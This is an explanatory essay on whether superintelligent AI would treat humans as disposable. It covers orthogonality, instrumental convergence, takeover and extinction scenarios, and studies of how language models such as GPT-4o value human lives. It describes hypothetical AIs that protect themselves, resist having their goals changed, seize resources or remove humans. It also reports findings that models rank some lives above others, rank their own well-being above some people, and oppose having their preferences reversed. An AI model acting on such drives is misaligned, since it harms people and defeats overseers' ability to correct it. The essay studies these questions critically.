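# Would advanced AI treat humans as disposable? The arguments, and the case for symbiosis

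## What it would mean for AI to treat humans as disposable

To treat something as disposable is to value it only for its present usefulness, and to discard it once it stops being useful or takes more resources to keep than it is worth. People treat paper cups this way. The question is whether an AI far more capable than people would treat humans this way, or would have some reason to keep them alive and well once it no longer needed their help. Writers have asked versions of this question since the 1860s, and AI researchers and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

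Suppose that an AI system runs data centres with the goal of proving as many mathematical theorems as possible. It relies on human technicians to replace failed drives and repair cooling pumps. The system pays them well, plans their rest and keeps the buildings safe, because tired and resentful technicians do worse work. Then robots arrive that can do the same work more cheaply. The system still has the same goal, but it treated the technicians well only because it needed their work, so it no longer has a reason to do so.

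### Not caring, not needing, and being in the way

Descriptions of a future in which AI treats humans as disposable often don't distinguish between an AI that does not care about humans, one that does not need them, and one that finds them in its way. Here, an AI cares about humans if it wants them to do well for their own sake, whether or not it feels anything.

Whether an AI cares about people, whether it needs them, and whether they are in its way are separate questions. Before the robots came, the system badly needed the technicians but did not care about them. Another system might have robots for every job and still want the technicians to flourish. The technicians can be in a system's way because they occupy land, use electricity that could run processors, and know where the off switch is. But a system that neither cares about them nor needs them may lose nothing by their presence if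 they have moved to a valley it has no plans for. A system that needs them can find them in its way because they might strike, and one that cares about them can still have other uses for their land and electricity.

A simple inequality keeps these apart. Let *v* be the value that the AI places on humans for their own sake. Let *b* be what its other goals would lose if humans went and the best substitute took over their work. Let *c* be what those goals would gain from the removal of humans (land, power, an end to interference), less the trouble of removing them. The AI then has reason to leave humans in place if

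*v* + *b* > *c*.

If the system doesn't care about people, *v* is zero. If it doesn't need them, *b* is zero, and if they are in the way, *c* is above zero. Suppose that at first *b* is 10 and *c* is 3, measured in theorems proved, and *v* is 0. The technicians stay. Then robots reduce *b* to 1, and the system would do better without the technicians. If *v* were 5, they would stay even after the robots arrived. If *v* were 1, they would not, so caring a little about the technicians does not guarantee that the system would keep them.

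Humans are disposable to an AI when *v* is zero and their survival depends entirely on how *b* compares with *c*. Such an AI is indifferent, meaning it gives human welfare no final value. A hostile AI would have a negative *v*. An indifferent AI may do no harm, since *c* is negative wherever removing people would be more trouble than it is worth. The inequality simplifies by treating humanity as a block, although an AI might have a use for a thousand people and none for the rest, and it covers only whether people survive, not how they live.

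### Goals, alignment and power

The difference between *v* and *b* rests on the distinction philosophers draw between final and instrumental value. An agent gives something final value if it wants that thing for its own sake, and instrumental value if it wants it as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses survival as an example in *The Superintelligent Will*. People mostly want to go on living for its own sake. An artificial agent might place no final value on its survival and still protect itself, because it can do little to achieve a future goal once it stops running. Bostrom also gives a warning that applies to the technicians. Designers might set things up so that an AI gets most of what it wants by serving people, but an AI that behaves well only for this reason would stop as soon as it expected to do better some other way.

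A system is aligned if it pursues the goals that its developers and the people affected wanted it to have, and misaligned if it pursues goals they did not want. Misalignment is different from indifference. An AI that put human safety above everything might lock everyone indoors, and it would be misaligned but not indifferent. A firm might also deliberately build a system that gives its technicians' welfare no weight. The word "misaligned" fits that system badly, because the developers wanted it and the technicians did not.

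A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. The definition covers only intellectual ability, so a superintelligence without robots or factories could still need human technicians, perhaps for years. A takeover occurs when AI systems seize effectively all power against the will of humans, whether or not they kill anyone. People could also lose their usefulness, and much else, without a takeover.

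Two claims about the goals of such systems recur throughout the debate, both as Bostrom formulated them. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis covers only which minds are possible, leaving open how likely each one is and how hard it would be to build.

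According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, because those means help with nearly any goal. Bostrom lists self-preservation, protecting current goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

If both claims are true, *v* could be zero however capable the AI became, and *c* would tend to be high, since humans control resources and can interfere. Neither claim bears on *b*. How long an AI would need people depends on robots, factories and wages, so estimating it requires a different kind of evidence.

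### What "symbiosis" means

People who hope for a lasting good relationship between humans and AI often call it symbiosis. The word comes from biology, where it doesn't imply that a relationship is good, though they tend to assume it does. Albert Bernhard Frank coined a form of it in 1877 in his work on lichens, and Anton de Bary soon defined it as the living together of unlike organisms. Biologists then argued for over a century about whether it should cover harmful relationships. According to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*, that argument is over, and current textbooks use the word for any close, long-term relationship between organisms of different species.

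Bosch, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research*, distinguish the three usual kinds of symbiosis by their effect on each partner's fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. In mutualism both partners gain. For example, rhizobia, bacteria that live in the roots of plants such as beans, supply the plant with nitrogen, and the plant feeds them in return. In commensalism one partner gains and the other neither gains nor loses. In parasitism one gains at the other's expense. *A realism-based approach to an ontological representation of symbiotic interactions* points out that a colony of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* may begin as a commensal, living harmlessly on a person, and turn parasitic later, when it causes an infection.

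A tapeworm and its host are in symbiosis, because the term covers harmful relationships as well as mutually beneficial ones. *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes* calls it a common mistake to use "symbiosis" as a synonym for "mutualism", and places the different kinds of symbiosis on a continuum along which a relationship can move. *A Developing Symbiosis* gives the continuum two axes, one for the effect on the microbe and one for the effect on the host, and a change of environment can shift a relationship along either. Some relationships both help and harm the host. According to Bosch and colleagues, the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* raises the risk of peptic ulcers and cancer of the lower stomach, but lowers the risk of oesophageal cancer and childhood asthma.

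The technicians and their AI system began in something like mutualism. If the system keeps supporting them after the robots arrive, the technicians become commensals. If supplying their food and electricity means proving fewer theorems, they become parasites, a role that discussions of AI and parasitism tend to give the AI. An AI that cared about the technicians might tolerate this indefinitely, but an indifferent one would have no reason to.

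Biologists also measure benefit by fitness, a standard people would not accept for themselves. Domestic chickens vastly outnumber their wild relatives, so by this measure they have benefited greatly from their association with humans, but fitness does not account for life in a cage. For humans and AI, the useful sense of mutualism is a relationship that leaves both parties better off than they would be without each other, a comparison that bargaining theory can make exact.

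### Possible outcomes for humans

Very roughly, the relationship could turn out in five ways.

- Humans and AI could remain partners, each better off for the other's presence, with humans keeping a real say over the terms.
- The AI could keep humans on its own terms, well or badly, as people keep animals. The technicians might live on a generous pension that the system could stop at any time.
- The AI could leave humans alone because they neither help nor hinder it. A great deal would then depend on how much land, energy and sunlight it left them.
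- AI could gradually replace humans in work, government and culture, without an attack or any one moment of defeat.
- Humans could go extinct, either because the AI killed them on purpose or because it remade their surroundings for its own ends and they could not live in the result.

One of these outcomes can lead to another. A partnership can become life on the AI's terms as people contribute less, and an AI that leaves humans alone this century may want their land in the next. An AI that takes over might keep people, ignore them or kill them, but people could also be replaced gradually without a takeover.

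People who disagree about which outcome is likely mostly seem to agree about which would be bad. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. It found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. When it paired opposing conclusions from different speakers, 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other, mainly because of differing causal claims and forecasts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether anyone could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample, and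 the language models had to fill in many unstated premises. Still, if the dispute is largely about mechanisms, it helps to know whether an argument is about what the AI would want, what people could still do for it, or what burden they would place on it.

### Origins of the question

The case of the technicians is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. Humans would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably live better than before. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, mend them and help make new ones. Butler recognized that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and that machinery was already helping to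 make machinery. The letter is partly a joke, and it ends with a call to destroy every machine. But it already describes the basic problem, which is that human safety would depend on machines needing people, while people themselves are working to remove that need.

Almost a century later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, cited and defended Butler's prediction. Many people had dismissed it because they believed nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) answered with programs that learned to play checkers well enough to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He compared the owner of such a machine to a slaveholder who wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient but cannot fully have both.

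Wiener also warned that a machine could do harm by following its instructions, without any struggle for control. A bottle factory told to maximise output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. If people cannot intervene in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire. This is an early statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem.

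In the same year, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider called the hopeful version symbiosis in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, whose larva depends on the tree's ovary for food. Licklider envisioned people setting goals, framing hypotheses and judging results while computers did the routine work between decisions.

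Licklider did not expect the symbiosis between people and computers to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group for the Air Force had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about 5 years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though the 15 might be 10 or 500. His fig tree differs from the machines in this respect, because it has no prospect of replacing the insect that pollinates it with a better one. He also refused to call large automated systems symbiotic if the remaining people mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. By that standard, the technicians in the data centres were never in a symbiosis, even while the system needed them.

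Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was blunter in 1970. He said that once computers had control, humans might never get it back and would live only as long as the machines allowed: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes the remark and argues that even a kind owner would leave people unfree. Minsky and Butler both pictured humans as domestic animals. Butler expected the machines to be free of avarice, jealousy and ambition, and people to look up to them as the best that anyone could aspire to be, whereas Minsky thought good treatment would be a matter of luck.

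## Whether greater intelligence brings concern for human welfare

The example stipulated that the theorem-proving system gave the technicians' welfare no final value. Some philosophers doubt that a system would keep giving it none as it grew more intelligent. Careful thought has sometimes led people to care about those they had ignored, and a superintelligence could think far more carefully than any person. If they are right, *v* would rise above zero without anyone building the concern in.

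The argument needs four premises:

- There are moral truths, or at least requirements that apply to every rational agent.
- A superintelligence would discover them.
- Discovering them would motivate it to comply.
- Complying would mean protecting humans.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the claim that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who learns them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three premises, and the argument needs every one of them to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 34%. If the argument fails, developers couldn't rely on intelligence alone to make an AI care about people, though they might still manage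 to build one that does.

If there are moral truths, a superintelligence would probably find them. Ethics is at least partly an intellectual task, and a superintelligence is by definition better than people at practically all such tasks. Moral knowledge might, however, require something besides reasoning, such as having suffered. Bostrom (2006) accepted that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, but held that its designers would still have to specify its original motivations.

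The premise about protecting humans is weaker than it looks. Moral truths would presumably cover every being that matters morally, and an impartial morality might favour replacing humans with beings that live better lives. An AI devoted to such a morality would benefit people only as far as that morality required. But most of the dispute has been about motivation.

### Bostrom's case for orthogonality

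Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, much as a route planner works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

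Someone might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would believe that killing people is wrong, and that this belief would motivate it not to kill. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation from its moral belief. A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire the motivating beliefs. Or a mind might have nothing like human beliefs and desires, and still search effectively for ways to reach its goal.

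Bostrom also borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still plan brilliantly, and we would need to know what he wants to predict what he will do, whether or not he is rational. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to moral facts. Perhaps every *fully* rational agent would grasp them and act on them, but a system could lack whatever faculty that requires and still be very good at getting what it wants.

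The orthogonality thesis is hard to refute, partly because it claims so little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often defend only the claim that intelligent agents with terrible goals are possible, then reason as if they had shown such agents to be likely. In 2012, Bostrom also wrote that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is a separate claim about engineering, and he made it years before developers began training large systems on much of what humanity has written.

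### Whether an AI would revise its own goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense, but object to its use in the standard argument for existential risk. That argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control. They argue that to get out of control, an AI would need human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. Existing chess programs are not a threat, however well they play, because they process nothing beyond the game. An adult playing against a small child can see that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a system that could reason beyond the game would be unable to question the goal of winning.

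Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. On the usual account, it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never concludes that killing all humans is bad or that some things matter more than Go. They call it arbitrary to say the program would have the first three thoughts but not the last two.

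Häggström replies that the program could consider all of these thoughts without accepting them. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, for example, because that is false. If "bad" means "bad for my goal", the program would be right to reject the thought that killing all humans is bad when the killing makes no difference to the number of games won. If "bad" means something else, such as reducing the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the program could accept that the killing would be bad and do it anyway, because its goal is to win at Go.

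An AI that reflects on its goal needs a standard for comparing it with other goals, and until it changes its mind, that standard is its present goal. An AI that wants to make paperclips would ask whether switching to preserving ecosystems would produce more paperclips, and the answer is usually no. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an AI couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that an AI that did so must have had a different goal all along, something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He concedes that this argument is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have paperclips as a stable final goal, which a believer in the Tall Order would deny.

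An AI might still change its goal for strategic reasons, without any moral insight. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a weaker, paperclip-maximising AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The weaker AI agrees because this leaves more paperclips in existence. Bostrom adds that an agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal so that others would trust it in a bargain.

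The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised versions. But people have many goals, which often conflict and which they only partly understand, so they have reason to revise them. Häggström suggests that human flexibility may come from this confusion rather than from intelligence. An AI with one precise goal would lack this reason to change it, while an AI with many confused goals might revise them, and the result would presumably depend on what those goals were.

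Häggström, drawing on a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, places orthogonality and the Tall Order at opposite ends of a range. If orthogonality holds, an AI could settle permanently on almost any goal. If the Tall Order is true, reflection leads every AI to the same goal. In between, a reflecting AI might be able to settle on only a limited number of goals, and developers would have to start it off close enough to a good one. Neither side has evidence that shows where on this range the truth lies. Müller and Cannon say that they could well be wrong and that, with so much at stake, the risk is worth investigating.

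### Deriving respect for others from agency

Moral behaviour might also come from the AI's reasoning about itself, even if there are no independent moral facts. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence with complex final goals would have to learn them, and so reason about what its goals should be. It would also see especially clearly that no sharp line divides one agent's goals from another's. Its reasoning about its own goals could therefore become ethical reasoning.

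This wouldn't help with an AI whose goal was simple enough to specify in advance. A blurred line between agents also doesn't determine where the AI would place humans. The theorem-proving system might struggle to separate its own goals from those of its copies, yet easily distinguish its own goals from the technicians'.

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, want to make AI safe through logic. They rely on an argument that the philosopher Alan Gewirth published in 1978. From the point of view of an agent, it runs roughly as follows:

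1. I act for purposes that I consider worth pursuing.
2. Whatever my purpose, I need freedom and a basic level of well-being in order to act.
3. I must therefore claim a right to both, which means holding that others ought not to take them from me.
4. My ground for this claim is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents with purposes have the same ground, so I contradict myself unless I grant them the same right.

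Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of those their actions affect, as well as their own. Kornai and colleagues hold that it applies to any AI that can act with a purpose and reason rationally. If so, more capable systems would be safer, because better reasoners would be less likely to miss the contradiction. They call this a "safety dividend", and contrast it with human values imposed from outside, which an AI might discard as it developed. Kornai's earlier paper *Bounding the impact of AGI* had made its result conditional on a formal demonstration that Gewirth's argument is conclusive. In 2019 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalised the argument and checked it with a theorem prover.

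A theorem prover can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. The step most open to doubt is the one from needing something to claiming a right to it. The AI that runs the data centres needs electricity for everything it does. It can want the power left on, and act to stop anyone from cutting it, without thinking that cutting it would be wrong. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to others. It can even accept that it and the technicians have equal reason to defend themselves against each other.

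The proof might also be sound but not change what the system does, just as people often eat cheesecake when they know they shouldn't. Kornai and colleagues call this Hume's problem. They expect advanced AI to combine a part that reasons with a part that optimises, but they don't claim to know which should control the other or how to arrange it. Much of their proposal is still a research plan, starting with experiments on systems that can affect the world only by proving theorems.

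Even an AI that accepted the principle might misapply it. Kornai and colleagues think that the sanctity of life makes little sense as a value among beings that can be restarted with little or no loss. An AI that judged harm by its own case might badly underestimate what death means to a human, who can't be restarted.

### Whether many values would include human welfare

The paperclip maximiser and the Go program each have a single goal. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no capable agent could work like that. An animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness has tended to go with poison. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they stand in for natural selection by screening out bad options before they kill the animal. Pain, hunger, fear, curiosity and social norms all work this way. They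 deal with different problems over different timescales, they often conflict, and nothing in the organism combines them into one score.

Heylighen thinks that intelligence depends on having many values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. Outside chess, the possibilities are unlimited. An agent therefore has to know what is relevant before it starts calculating, and Heylighen argues that it uses its values to decide this. An AI that tried to judge everything by its effect on paperclip production would never finish, since its list of obstacles alone would have to include hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds. An agent with many values avoids this problem and is also less extreme, because its competing concerns limit one another.

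The argument about calculation seems to prove too much, because it would also rule out successful chess programs. These have one goal and beat every human without examining 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, because they use good estimates of which positions are promising. A capable agent needs many such shortcuts, but all of them could serve a single final goal. Heylighen might answer that chess is a closed world and that shortcuts from one problem rarely carry over to another. That is a good reason to think a general agent with one goal would be hard to build, but he would need a further argument to show that it is impossible. An AI could also be dangerous without dealing with every conceivable obstacle, since it could ignore termites, for example, and still act against people.

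Even if Heylighen is right that every capable AI will have many values, human welfare need not be among them. The theorem-proving system could also come to value elegance and novelty, and *v* would still be zero. Evolution gave wolves many values, none of which concerns the welfare of deer, and Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness at the most basic level. Having many values might keep an AI from doing anything drastic just to prove theorems, but whether those values would protect people depends on where they came from.

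Heylighen responds that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, learn from human writing, and most published writing condemns murder and fraud. He argues that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. These systems also did not have to compete for food or territory. Developers and users select them for usefulness, so he sees no reason for them to develop a drive to dominate.

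This is a better reason for hope than plurality, but it is about how people make one kind of system and doesn't show that intelligence in general brings concern for humans. The human writing that models learn from also includes war propaganda and a good deal of indifference to strangers. A model might reproduce people's moral judgements accurately without wanting anyone to do well for their own sake, and Heylighen says that current systems have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values. He also warns that a developer who forced a model to maximise one measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes in that measure, so later training could undo some of what the model had absorbed from text. Researchers can measure how much weight existing models give to human lives.

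### Whether an AI that cared would know what is good for people

An AI might value human welfare highly and still be wrong about what it is. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer assumes that a superintelligence wants to follow human wishes and asks what that could mean once it has options no human could have thought of. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so he imagines that ants had somehow made humans do what the ants would want, according to the ants' own concepts.

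In one version, people build bridges for the ants, spear anteaters and take no interest in anything else. When a disease starts killing the colonies, people can do nothing because they have never studied disease. In another, people can act more freely and are rewarded with satisfaction when they kill an anteater close to a colony. They set up enormous anteater farms, release the animals beside the ants and spear them, sometimes too late. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

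Some rules might prevent the farms, but they cause other failures. People who may only give the ants information can tell them where food and predators are, but cannot explain a fungus to them. If people may act only in ways that the ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal. Conitzer also imagines people who treat the ant hill as sacred but may do anything else to protect it. They fill Mars with laboratories and expand through the galaxy to keep the ants safe. The ants stay on Earth exactly as they were, although they might have liked to spread to other planets too.

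In the last version, people try to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be acting mainly on its own view of what is good for ants.

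The obvious difference is that people can talk. A technician can tell the AI that he is in pain or wants to leave, and it can take him seriously without a theory of counterfactual preferences. The analogy is more worrying for large and permanent changes, such as altering human bodies or moving people off the Earth, because people might agree to them without understanding them. Conitzer sees little reason to be confident that people will always be able to follow AI's decisions, even with enough effort and help. He points out that after a century physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics. He also considers an AI that surpasses people intellectually but cannot know what being human feels like. If it cared about people, it would have a reason to keep asking them about their experience.

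Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well might require answers to all the main problems of philosophy. He doesn't think researchers should give up, because computer scientists often find good approximate methods for problems they cannot solve exactly. One of these philosophical problems is whether there are moral truths. If there are, people might feel more comfortable leaving choices they cannot understand to a superintelligence, since it would be more likely than they are to work out what is right. They would still have to hope that what is right is also good for them.

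## How current AI models weigh human lives

Large language models will answer questions about whose lives they would rather see saved, so researchers can look in existing systems for signs of *v*, the value an AI places on humans for their own sake. The best-known figures come from models that developers released in 2024 or earlier and have since replaced. In much of the work from 2026, researchers study whether a model's answers are related to its behavior.

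### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they used only about 9,000, favouring pairs where the preference looked close. They put each chosen pair to a model 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

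They then looked for a set of numbers that would reproduce the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next around a mean *μ*(*x*), with variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability that the language model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a probability of 50%, and a gap of one standard deviation gives about 84%.

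No utilities could reproduce a model's choices if it preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. But for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found utilities that correctly predicted 92.0% of its preferences on pairs they had not used to fit them. The same procedure applied to random answers predicted 50.3%. This suggests that GPT-4o's answers follow a consistent pattern, though it doesn't show what produces that pattern.

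To compare lives, the experimenters varied the number of people as well as the group they belonged to. For each group *X*, they fitted the curve

*U*<sub>X</sub>(*N*) = *a*<sub>X</sub> ln(*N*) + *b*<sub>X</sub>,

in which every doubling of the number *N* adds the same amount of utility. The exchange rate between two groups comes from the numbers at which their curves reach the same height.

Suppose that a model picks "100 people saved in country A" over "100 people saved in country B" in 16 answers out of 20. If the variances add up to 1, the two means differ by 0.84, since Φ(0.84) is about 80%. If the slope *a* is also 0.5 for both countries, the model becomes indifferent when the number saved in B is multiplied by a factor *r* such that 0.5 ln(*r*) = 0.84, which gives *r* ≈ 5.4. In the model's choices, one life in A would then be worth about 5.4 lives in B.

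The result is very sensitive to the slope. The same 16 answers out of 20 give an exchange rate of 2.3 with a slope of 1 and about 29 with a slope of 0.25. A model that barely distinguishes between saving 100 people and saving 500 can therefore have an extreme exchange rate even if it only mildly favours one country.

We can't measure *v* directly from the utilities because they have no natural zero. But wherever the slope is positive, the model prefers that more people be saved. An indifferent system that answered honestly would have a slope of about zero, unless the survivors were useful to it.

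### How GPT-4o ranked people and itself

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would give up roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. Among the 11 countries they compared, it ranked Nigerian lives highest, followed by Pakistani and Indian ones, with British and American lives at the bottom. If asked directly whether it values one country's people above another's, the model may say that it doesn't.

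The paper also claims in its introduction that AI systems value their own existence above human well-being. One of its sample questions seems to test this by offering a choice between saving OpenAI's model weights from permanent deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness. But the finding that GPT-4o is "selfish" comes from a different experiment, which compared years of healthy life (quality-adjusted life years, a standard unit in health economics) given to various people and to the model itself. GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American and below that of the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai.

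This is weaker than GPT-4o preferring its own survival over human lives, because well-being is different from continued operation, and it isn't clear what a year of healthy life would be for a language model. GPT-4o also showed little preference for AIs in general. It ranked "other AI agent" below the middle-class American and most of the named individuals, and above only Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin.

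Two further results are more relevant to what a powerful system might do. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and compared these scores with the models' utilities. They found that more capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force, and also to having their own preferences reversed in future. They report a correlation with capability of about −64% in both cases. Only the first trend is reassuring, since people might need to reverse the preferences of a system whose values had turned out badly. Mazeika and colleagues note that the second trend doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

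Extending either trend to a superintelligence would be risky. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which the best of these models already scored close to 90%. They also found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the trends may come more from human writing than from intelligence, and a system that learned mainly in some other way might not follow them. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so the trends would not refute it even if they continued.

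### Wording, answer order and neutral options

A person asked to choose between saving 100 strangers in one country and 100 in another might refuse, or pick one without much of a preference. Critics of the exchange rates suspect that models do something similar.

Answer order is the easiest of their worries to address. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this habit as a way of expressing indifference. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but its choice changed when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders turns a habitual "A" into a 50–50 split, and this made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate across many models. So answer order alone probably doesn't explain the ranking of countries.

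Changing the wording weakens the finding more. The original question asked which of two pieces of news the model would prefer, for example that some Americans or some Japanese people had escaped death from a terminal illness, without saying what happened to the other group. A reader reran the experiment with the published code, but changed each option to state that the other group died. GPT-4o had valued one Japanese life at about 6.2 American lives under the original wording, and valued it at about 1.7 under the new one. The ratio for atheists over Christians fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The model still valued Americans and Christians less, but by much smaller margins.

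The paper's first author replied that the question deliberately compared states of the world, and that stating who dies describes a different state. He added that the exchange rates moved much closer to one-to-one when models could reason before answering. His reply defends the method but somewhat weakens the headline claim that "GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life." That claim sounds like a prediction about decisions, and a system making such decisions would usually have information about what happened to the people it didn't save, and time to reason before answering.

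To check whether wording affected the results, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them and placed them inside software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. But the questions were still vague about what happens to the other group. A high correlation across many outcomes can also hide shifts in the small gaps between countries, and a small gap can greatly change an exchange rate.

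The same reader found a problem with the result about the model's own well-being. The smaller GPT-4o-mini valued years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when the question specified that "you" meant an AI assistant. It valued them even less when they went to an AI assistant described in the third person. Perhaps it answered the first version as a person would. If GPT-4o did the same, its apparent selfishness may partly imitate how humans answer questions about themselves.

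Results also depend on whether the model can give a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in different countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, where every point favoured one country or the other, the model produced a hierarchy of countries. With a neutral midpoint added, it consistently valued the lives equally. GPT-4o may treat the lives as equal and break ties in a consistent direction when it has to, as a person might by always favouring the poorer country. But tie-breaking wouldn't explain choosing fewer lives over more, so if such choices persisted under clear wording, they would be evidence of a real bias.

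Experiments on other models have had mixed results. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and they gave one of these answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions about their stated preferences. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which tested social bias and not decisions about saving lives, found that a neutral option rarely moved a model's preferences by more than 5 percentage points. When a model did choose, its preferences were much the same as when it had to choose. The two results are compatible because a model might decline nine questions out of ten and show its usual bias on the tenth. An AI that dispatches ambulances cannot decline to choose, although an AI that gives advice often can.

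The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium later applied a similar method to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. Ratios obtained this way need the same checks on wording and neutral answers before they provide much evidence about the models' values.

### A preference for text written by models

A model could also disadvantage people without ranking their lives. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, tested how language models choose between two items, such as products or academic papers, when a person has described one and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 has described the other. The models mostly favoured the item described by a model. If companies let such systems choose suppliers or job applicants, the systems might discriminate against people who write without AI.

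The models may have chosen the model-written descriptions because they were better. To check this, the experimenters asked human judges to choose as well. The study was published in PNAS in 2025, and the later dispute over it concerned these judges and the datasets. Alternatively, each model may have recognised and favoured its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the results by comparing which model wrote each text with which model chose it, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. A shared taste for a certain style would explain this better than each model favouring itself.

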